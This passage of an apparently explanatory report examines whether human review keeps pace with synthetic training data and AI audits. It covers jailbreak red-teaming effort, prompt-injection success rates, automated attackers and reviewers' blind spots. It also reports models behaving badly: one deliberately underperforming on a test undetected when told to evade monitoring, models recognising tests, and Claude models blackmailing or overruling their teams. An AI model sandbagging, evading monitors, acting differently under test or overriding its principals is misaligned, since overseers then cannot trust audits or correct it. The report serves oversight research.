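Neither study directly compared the two repairs on the same human finding. A developer could do this by training one copy of a model on new examples of the correct behaviour and another on data regenerated from a revised principle, using the same amount of new data for each. Testing both copies on the original fault, on situations unlike it, and on ordinary requests would measure each repair's precision, reach and side effects.

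## Whether human checking keeps pace

New training data and revised principles can fix many faults, but usually only after someone has noticed them. Developers are making more synthetic data, on more subjects, for more capable models. Whether people can still notice enough faults depends on whether the growth is in the amount of data, the range of subjects, or the models' capability.

| What grows | Do more people help? | Do better tools help? |
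|---|---|---|
| Volume of data | Hardly, since a small sample still gives the defect rate | Yes, for finding individual bad items |
| Number of distinct failure types | Yes, if they know different things | Yes, once somebody has described the type |
| Effort per finding | Yes, but each finding costs more | Yes, automated attackers can do much of the searching |
| Difficulty of judging one item | Little, if they all miss the same errors | Partly, but somebody still has to judge |

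### What a human judgment costs

Volume alone is the easiest of these problems to handle, because the sample needed to estimate a defect rate hardly depends on the size of the dataset, but a developer still has to decide how much human checking to pay for.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each kind of data, and in one further test $13,000 on human data. They scored each trained model by how often a judge model rated its answers above reference answers.

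A human comparison cost an estimated $1.30, based on what Anthropic paid the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming study. A synthetic comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 would therefore buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. At $13,000, human data did better than the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it still did worse on summaries.

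More synthetic data eventually stopped helping. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that further examples from one small generator and one judge add little new information. Someone who read 20 of the model's answers at the $1,000 budget would probably have found three or four that broke off.

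The study is about training data, and checking needs far fewer judgments than training does. Training on 769 human comparisons barely improved the models, but finding no defects in a spot-check of 769 items would put the defect rate below about 0.4%. However, $1.30 pays for reading only a short item. Reading 100 of Li and colleagues' long test pairs takes about 60 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the roughly $280 an hour that Anthropic's contract engineers reportedly earn.

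Human judgments also vary in quality. One of the human datasets used Reddit votes as a stand-in for preferences, and training on it made all three models worse. People also sometimes disagree about which output is better. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons. The judge model's choices matched each researcher's about as often, so its win rates are a rough measure.

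Banerjee and colleagues found that splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally worked less well than spending it all on the better kind. However, they only combined the two in one training set and didn't pay people to find faults in the synthetic data. They suggest testing whether small amounts of targeted human data could raise the limit that synthetic data reaches. Using human data this way would be closer to spot-checks and red-teaming.

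### More types of failure

If new subjects, languages and tools bring ten new types of failure each month and a team repairs eight, the backlog grows by two a month. Hiring helps most when the new people know things the current team doesn't. A second English-speaking programmer will mostly find the same failures as the first, while a pharmacist may find new ones.

Anthropic covers more situations by having people describe them and models carry out the conversations. Its automated behavioural audit of Claude Sonnet 5 started from about 1,450 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model without the usual safeguards worked through each scenario twice, for about 2,900 sessions in all. It could play the user, write Sonnet 5's instructions, invent tools and their results, or give Sonnet 5 access to a real, isolated computer. It could also rewind a conversation and try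 something else, so one session could contain dozens of conversations.

Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, then scored each session on several dozen qualities, from deception to warmth. Most of the human judgment in this audit goes into the scenarios and the definitions of the qualities. Writing the scenarios would take about 360 hours at 15 minutes each, but Anthropic can reuse them for later models. Reading 2,900 sessions at 20 minutes each would take about 970 hours for every model.

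One of the qualities is "wet blanket", a tone that is too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 scored slightly worse on it than Sonnet 4.6, which fits early users' complaints that Sonnet 5 was preachy. The audit could measure this problem because someone had already named and defined it.

The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Some scenarios are deliberately open-ended and can reveal unexpected behavior, but a fault outside the defined qualities could appear in many sessions without affecting a score.

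### Hours of attack

Red-teamers now take longer to break the best-protected models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 give later figures.

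| Period | Target | Searchers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | A leading model, on biological misuse | UK AI Security Institute | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| Six months later | Another leading model, on biological misuse | UK AI Security Institute | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack |
| Reported May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model | UK AI Security Institute | About 6 hours | Hacking advice |
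| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Participants in a bug bounty | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | UK AI Security Institute | A brief first test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

The rows differ in target, subject and searchers, so they don't form a single trend. Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team, calls hours a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The same model could take about five hours to break on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the estimated cost of reliably breaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000.

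Many of these systems have separate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier stops an attack, testers learn little about what the model learned in post-training. A one-week bug bounty that included Sonnet 5 is more informative because the Claude models in it had no such protection. Expert red-teamers tried prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic reports that 1.41% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19% against Sonnet 5.

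This is good for users, but it gives developers less to learn from. A team that makes 5,300 attempts would get about 75 findings from Sonnet 4.6 and ten from Sonnet 5. To get 75 from Sonnet 5, it would need more than seven times as many attempts, or better ways of searching.

### People and automated attackers

Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts cheaply, but their success also depends on the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested over 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them attack other models using methods based on human tactics, such as role-play, emotional appeals and gradual escalation. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

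Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, succeeded more often. Their scores in the social sciences predicted success better than those in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. Success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. If a is the attacker's score on the test and t is the target's, the capability gap is

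δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)),

and the typical relationship with the success rate s was

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

To forecast how people would do, the researchers assumed a human attacker who scores 89.8%. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

No people took part in the experiment, and an exam score is a crude measure of a red-teamer's skill. Panfilov and colleagues point out that when people find a trick that works on one request, they reuse it on others. People have also invented tactics that automated systems did not find on their own, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

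Data from human attackers also suggest that capability matters less than the formula implies. In a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to the work companies put into them.

The two results can both be right. Panfilov and colleagues varied the attackers and fitted a separate curve to each target, while the competition compared models with very different safeguards. An attacker less capable than the target may be at a disadvantage, but so far a company's investment in safeguards seems to matter more. The forecast for human attackers could still come true as models improve.

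Anthropic's prompt injection tests allow a rough comparison between human attackers and an automated one called Shade. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded against models without extra safeguards.

| Target and task | People in the bug bounty | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 0.41% | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | 0.07% | 7.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.10% | 0.31% |
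| Claude Sonnet 5, computer use | 0.07% | 2.25% |

Shade succeeded more often in every row, but the comparison favours it. It practised on the scenarios used in its tests and had 200 attempts at each, while the people attacked different scenarios. The bounty also accepted only one successful attack per person for each scenario and model, which lowered the human success rate.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Three judge models checked every apparent success, so the decision about what counted as a finding was also largely automated.

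People still supply many of the ideas for attacks. Shade's developers draw on human insights to improve it, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts use their own software to send a model thousands of prompts. Anthropic's newest prompt-injection benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a competition among human red-teamers, chosen because they worked on several models. Developers can easily repeat those attacks on every new model. The benchmark will become less useful as models learn to resist them, and then people will have to find new ones.

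### Errors that people approve

More attempts and larger samples don't help if people don't recognize a fault when they see it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this will become a serious problem when AI agents do research on AI safety. Much of the argument also applies to synthetic training data.

Training rewards whatever people approve of, which is part of the problem. If people reject the errors they notice, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones they don't notice. Suppose a generator has 100 types of fault that are easy to see and 100 that are hard to see, and in each round of checks people find and repair 80% of the remaining easy types and 10% of the remaining hard ones. After two rounds, 4 easy types and 81 hard ones are left.

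| | Before any repairs | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy types present | 100 | 4 |
| Hard types present | 100 | 81 |
| Types people would find in the next round | 90 | about 11 |

The number of findings has dropped by 87%, but the number of faults by only 57%. Anyone who relied on the findings would greatly overestimate how much the data had improved.

Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who checks the code could easily overlook the file name. When agents produce a lot of work quickly, reviewers also have less time for each piece. Adding reviewers gives each one more time, but the new reviewers may have the same blind spots.

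Models' written reasoning is also becoming less useful to reviewers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its private reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a clean transcript may well reflect good behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of good behaviour than before.

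A developer can make some judgments easier by breaking a difficult question into smaller ones, or by having a model point out the steps on which an answer depends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these methods on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, since the experts' answers show whether the method helped. But they expect some of the smaller questions to still require judgment. They also warn that uncertainties in separate pieces of evidence may have a common cause, so ten reassuring results can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

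### Models that recognise a test

A reviewer can judge a transcript correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model if it behaves differently when its input looks like a test. In about 6% of the audit transcripts, Sonnet 5 wrote that it might be in a test, usually in the most extreme scenarios. In one transcript, its reasoning included "this is obviously a scenario designed to test".

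A model could also suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Sonnet 5's activations and also asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. Both methods distinguished fully simulated conversations from real use, but their results differed for more realistic scenarios. The activations did not separate scenarios based on real coding sessions from the sessions themselves, while the model's ratings did to some extent. The ratings did not separate invented scenarios on a real computer from real use.

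Anthropic says models' awareness of being tested has so far had only modest effects on their behaviour, but it considers the trend concerning. If the effects grew, audits could be badly misleading. For example, a model might misbehave in 5% of situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspected 60% of an audit's scenarios, the audit would measure a rate of 2.6%, about half the rate in real use. Running ten times as many sessions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

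More realistic scenarios are the best available remedy. Anthropic based some on real sessions, including 86 that offered good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. But Anthropic notes that some high-stakes situations have no real transcripts to build on.

### Whether amplification makes up for scarce findings

The optimistic view is that people don't need to find many faults, because models can generate many queries from each one. If each finding yields more than 2,000 queries, as with the automated repair agent A3, 100 human findings a month would produce over 200,000. One repair can also fix faults that nobody has found. For example, training on Kutasov and colleagues' advice conversations reduced blackmail in situations quite unlike the training data.

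Critics can reply that amplification also multiplies the flaws people miss. If the generator writes in a condescending tone that reviewers don't mind, every repair dataset it writes will teach that tone. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar danger in automated research, where a flaw in a measure of safety affects all later work that relies on the measure.

Whether human checking keeps pace depends largely on whether the faults people miss have the same causes as the ones they find. If people find 20 of a model's 100 types of fault, and each repair also fixes three other types, only 20 types could remain. If the repairs fix only what people found, 80 types will remain, and a dataset ten times as large will contain about ten times as many examples of them.

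The evidence supports each view for different faults. The advice conversations were effective well beyond their own subject, but Lynch and colleagues still found Claude models overruling their teams after the blackmail had largely stopped. People could at least recognise that fault when they read the transcripts. Amplification is riskier with faults that look acceptable in any single answer, such as a slightly moralising tone.

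Using one generator also changes how faults are distributed. If 50 people each write an equal share of a dataset, one writer's bad habit affects 2% of it, and a reader of 100 items would see about two examples. If one model writes everything, its bad habit can appear in almost every item. Readers will then see it in any sample, but they may take it for the data's normal style because they have nothing to compare it with. Adding some answers from people or a different model would give them a comparison.
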